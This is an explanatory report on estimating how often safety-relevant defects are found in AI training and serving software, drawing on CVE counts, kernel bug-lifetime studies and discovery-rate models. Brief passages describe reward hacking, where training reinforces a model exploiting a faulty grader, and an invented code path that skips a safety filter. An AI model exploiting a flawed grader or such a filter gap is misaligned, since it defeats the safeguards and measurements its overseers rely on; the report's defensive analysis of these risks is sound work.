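# Base rates for discovering safety-relevant defects in AI software infrastructure

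## What counts as a safety-relevant defect, and what a base rate measures

A base rate is the frequency with which an event occurs in a group of comparable cases. Insurers use one when they price a new driver's policy from the accident record of similar drivers. Software has base rates too, since large programs contain mistakes and people find some of them every month. Many programs have a public record of these discoveries. AI companies train and run their models on large software systems, but much of that software is private and has no such record. The record of comparable software is therefore the natural starting point for estimating how many mistakes the private systems contain, including mistakes that could weaken the measures meant to keep a model safe.

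People usually need the estimate as a forecast. A developer has to decide how many engineers to keep free for repairs next year. An auditor who found two problems in a three-week search has to decide how much weight to give that result, and a regulator may have to judge a company's claim that its safeguards worked all year. Each wants to know how many safety-relevant defects people will probably find in the company's systems over the next twelve months, and how many will remain undiscovered throughout that time.

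### Training and serving a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In the initial phase, the training software runs through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Later phases often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may run tests on the model's code, or it may be another language model that judges tone using written instructions. If the grader mistakenly gives bad behaviour a high score, training still reinforces it.

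Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it for signs of cheating or deception, either by reading it themselves or by using a monitoring program. This check is less useful if a grader also scores the reasoning, because training may then produce reasoning that scores well but no longer reveals much about how the model reached its answer. A company that wants to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore has a reason to keep it out of grading.

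The training stack is the software that prepares data, runs training, computes rewards and stores models. The serving stack is the software that runs the finished model and delivers its output to users, including any filters and monitors along the way. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe how logs and user feedback from running systems flow back into training data, so a mistake in serving can reach a later model. They also point out that changing a routing rule or retry policy can alter the makeup of a training dataset even if nobody changes the data sources or the training code.

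### Defects, vulnerabilities and safety-relevant defects

A defect is a mistake in code, configuration or system design that makes software behave differently than intended. The international vocabulary of software engineering (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) defines a defect more narrowly, as a work product's failure to meet its written requirements. The difference matters for training software. If the requirements for a grader never mention the chain of thought, a grader that reads it meets them, even though this defeats the grader's purpose. The same vocabulary allows "defect" to mean either a fault or the failure it causes. Counting faults is better, because one wrong line of code can produce a million wrong results.

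A vulnerability is a defect that someone could use to break a system's security. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, treats vulnerabilities as a subset of faults and judges them against a security policy that may be explicit or implicit. His example is a multi-user system that stores private data and has no access control. Ozment counts the missing control as a vulnerability in the design, even though a user who reads someone else's data defeats no security mechanism.

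A safety-relevant defect is one that weakens a safeguard, a measurement or a training condition that people rely on to keep an AI system safe, whether or not an attacker could use it. Three invented cases show how this category overlaps with vulnerabilities.

- A web page on which staff book computing time lets anyone on the internet run commands on the machine behind it. The machine holds no model, safeguard or test results and has no route to those that do. This is a serious vulnerability, but it is not safety-relevant. The same flaw on the server that stores the filter settings would be both.
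- A reward calculation should read only the model's final answer. The software splits the text in the wrong place for some tasks, and the grader reads the chain of thought as well. No outsider gains anything from this, so it is not a vulnerability. It is safety-relevant because developers will later rely on a training condition that did not hold. (AI companies have reported real defects of this sort.)
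- A safety filter should check every request. An engineer speeds up the handling of very long requests by sending them along a path that never calls the filter, and no error appears. The defect lets harmful requests through even if nobody is trying, and a user who notices can use it on purpose. It belongs in both categories.

The main public list of vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers these cases unevenly. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes the misdirected reward. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique does not normally count either, so a request worded to get past the filter would stay off the list. However, a specific vulnerability in an implementation of the technique can count, so the missing call to the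 filter might qualify. A search of CVE entries will therefore miss some safety-relevant defects.

### Four layers of an AI company's software

An AI company's software falls roughly into four layers, which differ in how much anyone outside can learn about their defects.

Shared open-source components, such as PyTorch, a library for training models, and vLLM, an engine for running them, are the most visible. Anyone can read their code and the dated record of changes to it, so researchers can trace both repairs and the changes that introduced the mistakes. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 such projects, which together depend on 11,508 packages. Some companies run this code more or less as published. For example, the vLLM project reports that the speed improvements behind one high-ranking commercial deployment are all in its public code or on their way there.

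Other companies work from modified copies. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), which lists the infrastructure the Chinese AI company has made public, includes an April 2025 note about its engine for running models. DeepSeek built the engine from an early copy of vLLM, more than a year old by then, and customized it heavily for its own models. Such a copy starts with every defect the original had when it was copied. It gets later fixes to the public version only if an engineer adds them, and the company's own changes add defects that outsiders cannot look for.

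In-house code for managing clusters, running data pipelines and launching training runs connects the rest of the stack. DeepSeek said one reason it didn't publish its whole engine was that the engine is closely tied to such internal tools. Defects in this code leave almost no public record. The CVE Program instructs its numbering authorities not to assign entries to products that were never publicly available, so the absence of CVE entries for a private training system is no evidence about its quality.

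Safety-specific logic is a layer by function, and parts of it may sit inside any of the others. It includes:

- reward routing, which decides what part of a model's output reaches which grader;
- filters on requests and answers;
- monitoring, which records behaviour and raises alarms;
- test isolation, which keeps a model under evaluation away from the answers and from outside networks.

This layer is probably a small share of the total code, but nearly every defect in it is safety-relevant, while only some defects in the other layers are. An estimate for the company's whole codebase can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the part that matters most. The other layers still need attention, because a defect's effect depends on what the software is doing. For example, if a shared library drops the last message of an unusually long batch, the defect is a nuisance in a spelling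 checker but safety-relevant when the message was meant for a safety monitor.

### Introduced, latent, found and exploited

A count of defects can refer to four different numbers. Introduced defects are those that people put into the software during a given period. Latent defects are in the software but not yet found. Found defects are those that the people responsible for the software learned of during the period, regardless of when they were introduced. Exploited defects are those that have been taken advantage of, which in reinforcement learning can happen without an attacker. For example, if a faulty grader gives full marks to empty answers, training will tend to produce a model that gives empty answers.

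A defect can be exploited while it is still latent. Ozment uses the term "secret vulnerability" for one whose discoverer has not told the vendor, the public, or an institution that passes reports on. An attacker may use it for months without it appearing in the company's records of discovered defects.

A latent defect here is one that nobody has noticed. Engineers also use "latent" in another sense. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) defines a latent, or dormant, fault as one that has not yet produced an error. The skipped filter in the invented case above is latent only in the first sense, because it is active every time a long request arrives.

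One identity connects most of these numbers:

latent at end = latent at start + introduced − removed

A defect counts as "removed" here when it leaves the latent stock, either because someone finds it or because an engineer deletes the faulty code for other reasons without learning that it was faulty. The table shows an invented system over three years.

| Invented figures | Latent at start | Introduced | Found | Deleted without being found | Latent at end |
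|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 210 |
| Year 2 | 210 | 50 | 110 | 10 | 140 |
| Year 3 | 140 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 200 |

In year 2 the company hires a team of reviewers. Discoveries rise from 40 to 110, and the latent stock falls by a third. If the company repairs what it finds, and the defects are about equally serious, the software is safer than it was, though anyone who follows only the number of discoveries will think it has got much worse. In year 3 the reviewers move to other work while engineers rush out a new training system. Discoveries drop to 30 and the latent stock rises back to 200.

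The repair condition matters because a known defect can go on doing harm until someone fixes it, and the fix may come long after the discovery. Ozment lists the discovery date and the patch date as separate events in a vulnerability's life. If a company finds 110 defects and repairs 20, the other 90 can still do harm.

Outsiders see at most the "found" column, and often only part of it. Truncation is the distortion that results when data contain only the defects already found. The same number of finds can come from very different stocks of defects, depending on detection sensitivity, which is the probability that a given search finds a defect that is there. To use invented figures again, 40 finds suggest about 400 defects before the search if sensitivity is 10 percent, but about 50 if it is 80 percent. Sensitivity depends on search effort, which covers the people, tools, computing and time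 used in the search.

### Reference classes and units

A reference class is a set of systems whose records are used to estimate the rate for a system that has no usable record of its own. For DeepSeek's engine, the obvious choice is public vLLM, which DeepSeek calls structurally similar. The class could also be all open-source serving engines, or all large programs written in the same languages, and these choices may give quite different rates. A broader class provides more data, but from software less like the target, while a narrow one may contain only a handful of systems and a few years of data. The rate of discovery also depends on how much people search for defects, so it may differ even between systems with similar code if many outsiders examine one and only people paid by the owner examine the other.

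The discovery rate is the number of defects newly found per unit of time, code or search effort, and the number is nearly useless without the unit. In an invented example, people spend a year looking for defects in two systems. They find 24 in system A, which has 400,000 lines of code and received 2,000 hours of search, and 12 in system B, which has 100,000 lines and received 300 hours.

| Invented figures | System A | System B |
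|---|---|---|
| Found per month | 2 | 1 |
| Found per thousand lines | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Found per 100 hours of search | 1.2 | 4 |

System A has twice as many discovered defects per month as system B, but half as many per thousand lines of code. An hour of search finds more than three times as many defects in system B, which may mean that B has more defects or that they are easier to find. A developer scheduling repairs needs the monthly figure, while an auditor who has searched for three weeks needs the hourly one. The figure per thousand lines, which ISO/IEC/IEEE call defect density, helps in comparing systems of different sizes, but as computed here it counts only discovered defects, not latent ones.

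The numerator needs to be defined as carefully as the unit. IEEE notes that counts of faults, failures and lines of code vary widely between organizations. By Ozment's definition, a developer who copies a faulty function into another part of a system creates two vulnerabilities, but the CVE Program gives a single entry to several products that are vulnerable because they share the same code.

Dates cause a similar problem. Ozment imagines a product that receives 0, 6, 10 and 18 security patches in its first four months, then gradually fewer, down to 6 in the twelfth. A curve drawn through those figures describes patch releases, and it describes discovery only if each patch fixes one vulnerability and takes about the same time to write. The choice of dates also affects defect lifetime, which is the time from the change that introduced a defect to its fix, or to its discovery where that date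 is known. A defect introduced in January 2024, found in January 2026 and fixed in June 2026 has a lifetime of 24 months by the date of discovery and 29 by the date of the fix.

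## Building a record of defects from advisories and patch histories

Researchers can estimate a base rate from two kinds of public record, advisories and patch histories. An advisory is a notice in which a vendor or project announces a vulnerability, usually under a CVE identifier. A patch history is the dated record of changes to a program's code. Advisories make defects easier to count, and patch histories show how long the defects had been in the code. Neither is kept for estimating rates, so researchers have to know what each entry represents and which dates belong to it.

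### How a CVE entry comes about

A researcher or vendor who finds a vulnerability can ask a CVE Numbering Authority for an identifier. These authorities include software companies such as Microsoft and Oracle as well as security firms. The identifier may exist for some time before the details become public. Once they do, the entry goes onto the CVE list, which feeds the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD analysts then summarize the flaw, link to advisories and discussions, list the affected products, and add a category and a severity score (Li and Paxson, 2017, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*).

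An entry can therefore have several dates, sometimes years apart. Li and Paxson extracted publication dates from the pages linked in about 3,000 entries. The median entry appeared in the NVD 27 days after the earliest public mention they could find. In an extreme case, people discussed a flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, on a public mailing list in July 2013, but its entry, CVE-2013-4119, reached the NVD only in October 2016. This flaw would fall in 2013 in a count by identifier year but in 2016 in a count by NVD publication date.

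### Why counts of the same software differ

One CVE entry can cover many bugs. For Firefox 150, Mozilla put 316 internally found bugs under three CVE entries, so those bugs added three to the year's total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) gives a figure of 271 for the same release, which covers the bugs that Mozilla's engineers found and fixed with one AI-assisted search.

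The grouping also makes faults harder to date, because one entry can cover mistakes introduced at different times. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) cites a single entry for missing checks in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers. Five changes over eight years had introduced those mistakes. A record meant for estimating rates should have one row per fault where possible, with the CVE identifier as a column.

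Some entries published in 2026 describe flaws found years earlier, but they still raise the total for 2026. According to Help Net Security, GitHub and the security company VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and filled in old records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to numbering authorities that are clearing their backlogs. Help Net Security warns that a dip in published entries often occurs because staff were on holiday or ill.

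A change in assignment policy can distort a series even more. The Linux kernel project became its own CVE numbering authority on 13 February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure it has used since. Three or four senior developers review every change that goes into a stable release and vote on whether it needs an entry, and their rule covers anything that fixes a weakness or an unexpected result. The project has published about 14 entries a day under this policy, roughly sixty times the rate between 2006 and 2018, when about 84 entries a year affected the kernel. Most of that increase is not evidence about the quality of the code.

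Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, notes that the kernel team assigns CVE entries to bugs knowing that some will not be real vulnerabilities, because any bug could turn out to be one. The team was the third-largest source of entries in 2025. It also tends to publish in large batches, days or weeks apart, so monthly counts for the kernel are nearly meaningless. It is therefore worth checking which authorities a jump in a CVE series came from. Epoch AI's online data explorer, *Cyber vulnerabilities*, breaks down the counts since 2020 by reporting organization.

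### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Published totals of CVE entries for 2025 differ by less than four percent. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 48,150 from CVE.ICU, a website that tallies CVE entries by year. Jerry Gamblin, a researcher who works from NVD and CVE Program data, counted 48,185, according to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026). FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, observed 49,972, according to Computer Weekly.

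VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, while CVE.ICU's count was 97,664 the next morning. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes VulnCheck's figure as the number of new vulnerabilities that numbering authorities have recorded since January. Cornelißen reports both totals without the detailed counting rules, so the reason for the gap of 2,558 is uncertain. One counter may use the year in the identifier and the other the publication date, or they may treat withdrawn entries differently. The kernel team, for example, rejects some entries that others have assigned to its code. The gap is too small to matter for most estimates, as long as the whole series comes from one counter.

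Entries came much faster in the second half of 2026. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) gives an NVD total of 45,207 from January to late July, or about 6,600 a month. Subtracting that from CVE.ICU's mid-November total leaves about 52,000 entries for the next three and a half months, or roughly 14,500 a month, compared with an average of about 4,000 in 2025. The two totals come from different counters, so this calculation gives only the rough size of the rise. Gamblin's comparison, which uses the same sources for both years, fits the same pattern. He found the first half of 2026 nearly 50 percent ahead of the first half of 2025, and by mid-November the total was already double that for all of 2025.

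Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching with AI tools. If he is right, search effort has changed a lot, and we cannot tell from the count alone whether the software got worse.

According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4 percent of these vulnerabilities, based on 1,363 entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Cornelißen presents these as entries for 2026, but Clubic says that VulnCheck added them to the catalogue in 2026. If so, some may be older vulnerabilities that attackers started using that year, in which case the percentage compares two different groups.

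VulnCheck calls the share stable, which means the number of exploited vulnerabilities has grown along with the total. Business Standard found no rise by late July in the US government's separate list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. VulnCheck and the government may require different evidence, and VulnCheck's figure covers nearly four more months.

The share for 2026 will probably change as attackers exploit more of the year's entries. VulnCheck put the median time from publication to exploitation at 80 days in the first half of the year. More than half of the year's entries came out after late July, so attackers have had little time to exploit many of them. Neither catalogue can be used to estimate how often models exploit a faulty grader during training, since that usually leaves no public entry.

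### Tracing a fix to the change that introduced the defect

The patch history contains the date of a fix, but someone has to work out when the defect was introduced. Kernel developers often do this when they fix a bug, adding a line that starts with "Fixes:" and names the change that caused it. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) describes a memory leak in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. A developer introduced the leak in August 2006 while fixing another bug, and nobody repaired it until August 2025. The fix names the 2006 change, so a script can read both dates and calculate a lifetime of 19 years.

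These tags come from people who understand the code, but most fixes lack them. Qu found about 448,000 kernel changes that mention "fix", and only about 124,000 of them (28 percent) have a proper tag. The tagged bugs are better documented than the rest, and Qu suspects they are also more serious. Some of the tagged bugs may be theoretical ones that nobody has triggered.

Even a correct tag may give the wrong date. The kernel's current history begins in April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the code to the version-control system Git without its earlier history, so a bug from 1999 appears to date from 2005. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed such cases from their hand-traced data because they would make bug lifetimes look too short.

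Large changes are another source of error. Przymus and colleagues inspected 23 of the changes linked to kernel vulnerabilities and found that most added whole features or reorganized existing code. One added a file system of more than 24,000 lines. Maintainers often combine many small patches into one before adding them to the kernel, so the recorded date may be later than the day a developer made the mistake.

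For projects without tags, researchers use line-tracing algorithms, often called SZZ algorithms after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who described the approach in 2005. The basic procedure has three steps.

1. Find a change that fixed a defect.
2. For each line that the fix deleted or altered, look up the earlier change that last touched it. Git has a command for this, called "blame".
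3. Treat those earlier changes as suspects and choose among them.

The algorithm underestimates a defect's lifetime if someone edited the faulty line for an unrelated reason after the defect was introduced, because it finds the later edit instead. It has nothing to trace if the fix only adds lines, and Li and Paxson left out 22.8 percent of their security fixes for this reason. This gap could matter for safety-specific code, because an engineer may repair a path that never called the safety filter by adding the missing call, and the basic algorithm would not date that defect.

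Li and Paxson always chose the most recent commit that could have introduced the vulnerability, which gives a lower bound on its lifetime. They checked 25 patches by hand, and all but one touched the originally insecure code. However, 6.5 percent of their vulnerabilities had estimated lifetimes under ten days, and inspection showed that in these cases a recent edit had hidden an older mistake.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on 1,171 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server, for which maintainers or researchers had already identified the changes that introduced them. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days, and the rule underestimated it by 347 days. They also tested a rule from the tool VCCFinder, which picks the change that the most lines trace back to. VCCFinder's developers had checked a sample by hand and reported 96 percent accuracy,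 but Alexopoulos and colleagues measured about 40 percent.

They concluded that a study of lifetimes doesn't need to identify the exact change, only its approximate date. Their method also traces the lines around newly added code, and takes a weighted average over all the suspects:

estimated date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here dᵢ is the date of suspect i, and bᵢ is the number of times the tracing led to it. Suppose three lines lead to a change made on day 100 and one line leads to a change made on day 500. The estimated date is then (3 × 100 + 1 × 500) / 4, or day 200.

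On the hand-traced cases, this method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average. Individual errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so an estimate for a single vulnerability can easily be wrong by two years. Most of these errors cancel in an average over many cases. The researchers put the 95 percent margin of error at about 395 days for averages over 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days for averages over 100. They set 20 as the minimum, so a company that has traced only a handful of its own defects this way has too few to report a reliable average lifetime.

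### What the lifetime studies measured

How long a vulnerability appears to last depends on which two dates a researcher compares. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) measured from the date a vulnerability first became publicly visible, considered only fixes made within a year of publication, and found a median of 34 days. This measures how quickly projects respond to known vulnerabilities, not how long the vulnerabilities had been in the code. The studies in the table try to measure the longer interval.

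| Study | Defects | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects | Last edit of the affected lines to fix | Half of project medians exceed 438 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects | Estimated introduction to last fix | Mean 1,501 days, median 1,078 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 kernel CVE entries | Introduction to fix in each maintained branch | Median 1,976 days |
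| Qu | 125,183 pairs of kernel bugs and fixes | Introduction to fix | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |

Li and Paxson started from the 80,741 entries in the NVD at the end of 2016 and kept those that linked to a fix in a public Git repository. Most of the 682 projects had only one vulnerability, while the Linux kernel had more than 900, so they calculated a median lifetime for each project as well as figures for the whole collection. A third of all the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years. These lifetimes are all lower bounds.

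Alexopoulos and colleagues chose fewer projects and studied each more closely. All 11 projects are written mainly in C or C++ and have at least 100 CVE entries each. They matched entries to fixes using identifiers in the patch history, links in the NVD, bug-tracker numbers and lists compiled by others. They found fixes for only about half of the 11,959 entries and could calculate lifetimes for 5,436. The average lifetime ranged from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

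The lifetimes in the combined data roughly follow an exponential distribution, at least up to about 5,000 days. This pattern would result if people had the same chance of finding each remaining vulnerability on any given day, no matter how long it had been there. The mean lifetime is 1,501 days, so half of the vulnerabilities are gone after about 1,041 days.

The two groups of researchers disagree about whether some types of vulnerability last longer than others. Li and Paxson found a median lifetime of 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database query, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues also saw differences between types when they pooled their projects. But the differences weren't statistically significant within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, which suggests that the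 pooled result arose because the projects had different mixes of types. When choosing a reference class, matching the project is therefore probably more important than matching the type of flaw.

The results of the kernel study by Przymus and colleagues need more careful interpretation. Developers maintain several older versions of the kernel, called long-term support branches, and copy fixes into them. The researchers counted a vulnerability separately for each affected version, which turned 6,464 entries into 32,857 observations with both dates. Their median of 5.4 years does not measure how long developers take to respond to a report. The researchers note that developers typically write and merge a patch for a confirmed vulnerability within hours or days.

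The median time from a vulnerability's introduction to its fix was 1,112 days in the newest kernel branch and 2,677 in the oldest. Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer kernels get fixes sooner and advise users to upgrade. But an old branch consists mostly of old code, so the vulnerabilities fixed there will tend to be old even if every branch gets the fix on the same day. The comparison can't separate these two explanations because it counts from when the vulnerability was introduced. To measure delays between branches, one would count from the first fix in any branch.

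Severity was barely related to how long defects lasted in either study that tested it. Li and Paxson found a correlation of −0.06 between severity scores and lifetimes, and Przymus and colleagues found almost no association in the kernel.

Qu's figures belong in a separate category because the records, which the article calls vulnerabilities, include every kind of bug with a usable tag. Only 158 of them mention a CVE identifier. Their average lifetime of 2.1 years is less than half the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for kernel vulnerabilities, probably in part because developers catch many ordinary bugs before a release, and those bugs often never get a CVE entry. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports that almost 30 percent of the bugs were fixed by the person who introduced them, after an average of 0.88 years, compared with 2.59 years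 for bugs that someone else fixed.

In Qu's data, the time before a fix also varied with the type of bug and the code it was in. Race conditions, which appear only when events happen in a particular order, took 5.1 years on average to be fixed. Bugs in graphics code took 1.4 years, while those in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, took 4.2. Qu suggests that automated testing explains the shorter time for graphics code and that a lack of testing explains the longer time for CAN bus drivers.

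A company's bug tracker is more like Qu's data, because it includes mistakes that engineers corrected within days. The vulnerability studies are the better comparison for estimating how long flaws survive in released software.

### Truncation and the claim that discovery is getting faster

Qu grouped the kernel bugs by the year developers introduced them and calculated the share found within a year. That share rose from 0 percent for bugs from 2010 to 31 percent for 2014, 54 percent for 2018 and 69 percent for 2022. Qu calls this real progress and credits better testing tools and more reviewers.

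The zero is suspicious because 57 percent of bugs in the whole data set were found within a year, and developers are unlikely to have caught almost none of the 2010 bugs that quickly. They probably fixed many of them in 2010 and 2011 without adding a tag. Qu credits the kernel developer Dan Carpenter with inventing the tag but gives no date.

The figures for 2010 allow a rough estimate of when regular tagging began. The recorded bugs from that year lasted 9.9 years on average, and a bug from the middle of 2010 could have lasted at most about 15.5 years by January 2026, when Qu collected the data. If tagged fixes were spread evenly from the start of regular tagging until then, the shortest recorded lifetime would be about 4.3 years, since the average of 4.3 and 15.5 is 9.9. That puts the start around the end of 2014. Assuming an even spread is crude, but any start well after 2011 would explain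 the zero. The comparison with 2010 is therefore weak evidence of how fast developers found bugs, and the 2014 figure may have the same problem.

Truncation affects the later years. Bugs from 2022 had been in the kernel for only three to four years when Qu collected the data, and any still undiscovered are missing. Bugs from 2018 had four more years to be found, so the record for that year includes more bugs that took a long time to find. This biases the average lifetimes, as Qu acknowledges. It also biases the share of bugs found within a year, whose denominator omits the undiscovered bugs, though Qu treats that share as a fairer comparison.

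An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that developers introduce 1,000 defects each year, and that lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 4 years. The proportion found within t years is 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 22 percent for one year and 58 percent for 3.5 years. Someone who collects the data after 3.5 years sees 583 of a year's 1,000 defects, of which 221 were found in the first year, so the first-year share appears to be 38 percent instead of 22 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for the periods over which Qu could observe each group.

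| Year introduced | Years until data collection | Invented: found so far, of 1,000 | Invented: share of these found within a year | Qu's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15.5 | 979 | 23% | 0% |
| 2014 | 11.5 | 944 | 23% | 31% |
| 2018 | 7.5 | 847 | 26% | 54% |
| 2022 | 3.5 | 583 | 38% | 69% |

The apparent share rises from 23 to 38 percent in the invented system even though nothing improves. Real kernel bugs have a different distribution, so the invented figures can't be subtracted from Qu's. But the same effect could explain the entire rise from 54 to 69 percent between 2018 and 2022. If 22 percent of the recorded 2018 bugs took more than 3.5 years to find, leaving them out to match the shorter period available for 2022 would raise the 2018 share to 54 / 0.78, or 69 percent. The 2018 group's average lifetime of 1.7 years doesn't rule this out.

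Discovery may still have become faster. A better test would use only years after tagging had become routine and apply the same cutoff to each, for example by counting only bugs found within three years of their introduction. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for an effect of modern automated testing on the lifetimes of memory-related kernel vulnerabilities up to 2020 and saw none. However, their data included only vulnerabilities with CVE entries, and many bugs found by such testing never get one.

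Truncation also affects which of Qu's two averages is more useful. Bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for all bugs fixed since 2005. Qu regards the 2025 figure as biased because it includes a backlog of very old bugs. But because the Git history began in 2005, a bug fixed in 2012 could have a recorded lifetime of at most seven years, while one fixed in 2025 could have a recorded lifetime of up to twenty. Including the earlier fixes therefore lowers the average. The 2025 figure is probably the better starting point for forecasting how old the bugs discovered next year will be.

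The same limit may contribute to a trend that Alexopoulos and colleagues report: the average age of vulnerabilities when fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Code in most of the projects they examined was also getting older, and older code can contain older vulnerabilities.

### Why survival curves don't recover the missing defects

Medical researchers have a standard method for studies that end before every patient has died. The Kaplan–Meier estimator calculates the proportion still alive at time t as

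S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where the product runs over all times tᵢ up to t at which someone died, dᵢ is the number of deaths at that time, and nᵢ is the number of patients who were still alive and under observation just before it. A patient who is alive when the study ends has an incomplete record, which statisticians call censored. The patient still counts in nᵢ up to that point, so the method uses the information that they survived at least that long.

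For software, "death" would be discovery. A defect nobody has found has no record, so it never counts in nᵢ. In the invented example, the estimator would start with only the 583 discovered defects and put the proportion still undiscovered at 62 percent after one year and zero after 3.5 years. The true figures are 78 and 42 percent. The kernel data are right-truncated, not right-censored as Qu calls them, because they leave out undiscovered bugs. The ordinary method does not correct for this truncation.

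Survival curves work for known vulnerabilities that are waiting for a fix. Once a kernel vulnerability has a CVE entry, anyone can check which branches still lack the fix and count those branches as censored cases. Przymus and colleagues planned their analysis this way, but they excluded cases without a fix date, so their published medians cover only completed repairs.

Other statistical methods for truncated data compare groups observed for different lengths of time. These can correct the relative speed of early and late discoveries within the longest period observed, but they can't show how many defects remain undiscovered after it. A system that had only 583 defects, all found within 3.5 years, could leave the same record as the one that started with 1,000. Telling the two apart requires either an assumption about how the distribution continues or evidence from a separate search.

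## Testing whether the discovery rate is falling

When people find fewer defects in a system each year, the obvious explanation is that fewer remain. Suppose a system contains 200 undiscovered defects, and people have a 10 percent chance of finding any one of them in a given month. They will find about 20 in the first month, and about 10 a month once only 100 remain. The discovery rate falls in proportion to the number of remaining defects, so an analyst can use the rate to track that number, which can't be observed directly.

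This reasoning works only if the code base and search effort stay constant and the defects are comparable. New code brings new defects, which can keep the rate up while the old ones run out. Search effort affects the rate too, as in the earlier example of the company that hired reviewers.

Differences in how easy defects are to find are harder to notice. In a hypothetical system, each of 50 easy defects has a 20 percent chance of being found each month, and each of 500 difficult ones has a 0.2 percent chance. People would find about 11 defects in the first month and fewer than two a month a year later, a fall of 85 percent. The number of undiscovered defects would fall by only 11 percent, because nearly all the difficult ones would remain.

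### Models of the discovery rate

The usual baseline is the constant-rate Poisson model, in which finds occur independently of each other at an average rate that never changes. The probability of exactly k finds in a period of length t is

P(k) = (λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!

where λ is the average number of finds per unit of time. If λ is 4 a month, about 96 percent of months will have between one and eight finds. A drop from eight in one month to two in the next is therefore weak evidence of a decline.

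Goel and Okumoto proposed the best-known model of a shrinking stock in 1979. It keeps the random arrivals but makes the expected rate proportional to the number of defects still undiscovered:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of defects found by time t, a is the expected number people would find if they searched forever, and b is the rate at which they find each remaining defect. The expected discovery rate at time t is the slope of m(t), abe^(−bt).

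With the invented values a = 200 and b = 0.1 per month, the rate starts at 200 × 0.1, or 20 finds a month. After a year it is 20 × e^(−1.2), or about 6. By then people have found about 140 defects, and about 60 are left. The number left always equals the current rate divided by b, so an error in b directly affects the estimate of what remains.

Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, dropped the assumption of steady effort. They reasoned that an operating system attracts more attention as more people install it, and loses attention once a newer product competes with it. Their logistic model is

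dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

where Ω(t) is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t, and B is the total that people will eventually find. A sets the speed of discovery, and C depends on how many vulnerabilities people already know about at the start. In the first equation, the factor Ω represents growing attention and B − Ω represents the shrinking stock. The rate peaks at AB²/4, when people have found half the total.

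With the invented values A = 0.001, B = 200 and C = 0.195, and time in months, people know of 5 vulnerabilities at the start and find about one a month. The rate peaks at 10 a month around month 18 and falls back to about one a month around month 37. So the rate is about one a month both when 195 vulnerabilities are left to find and when only 5 are left.

A good fit to this model doesn't prove that the software is running out of vulnerabilities. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the late decline in discoveries both to reduced attention and to fewer remaining vulnerabilities, and the curve can't separate the two causes. B is the number of vulnerabilities that people will find if attention follows the assumed path. If a product loses its users early, B may be far below the number in the code.

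### How little a short series can show

The invented models in the next table all predict 90 finds in the first six months. The first three follow the Goel-Okumoto curve.

| Invented model | Finds in months 1–3 | Finds in months 4–6 | Left after six months | Finds in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 200, b = 0.1 | 52 | 38 | 110 | 77 |
| a = 400, b = 0.043 | 48 | 42 | 310 | 124 |
| a = 1,000, b = 0.016 | 46 | 44 | 910 | 157 |
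| Constant rate of 15 a month | 45 | 45 | No finite number | 180 |

A Poisson count of 45 has a standard deviation of about 7, so observed counts of 48 and 42 could easily come from any of these models. A developer planning repairs would have to allow for 77 to 180 discoveries over the next year.

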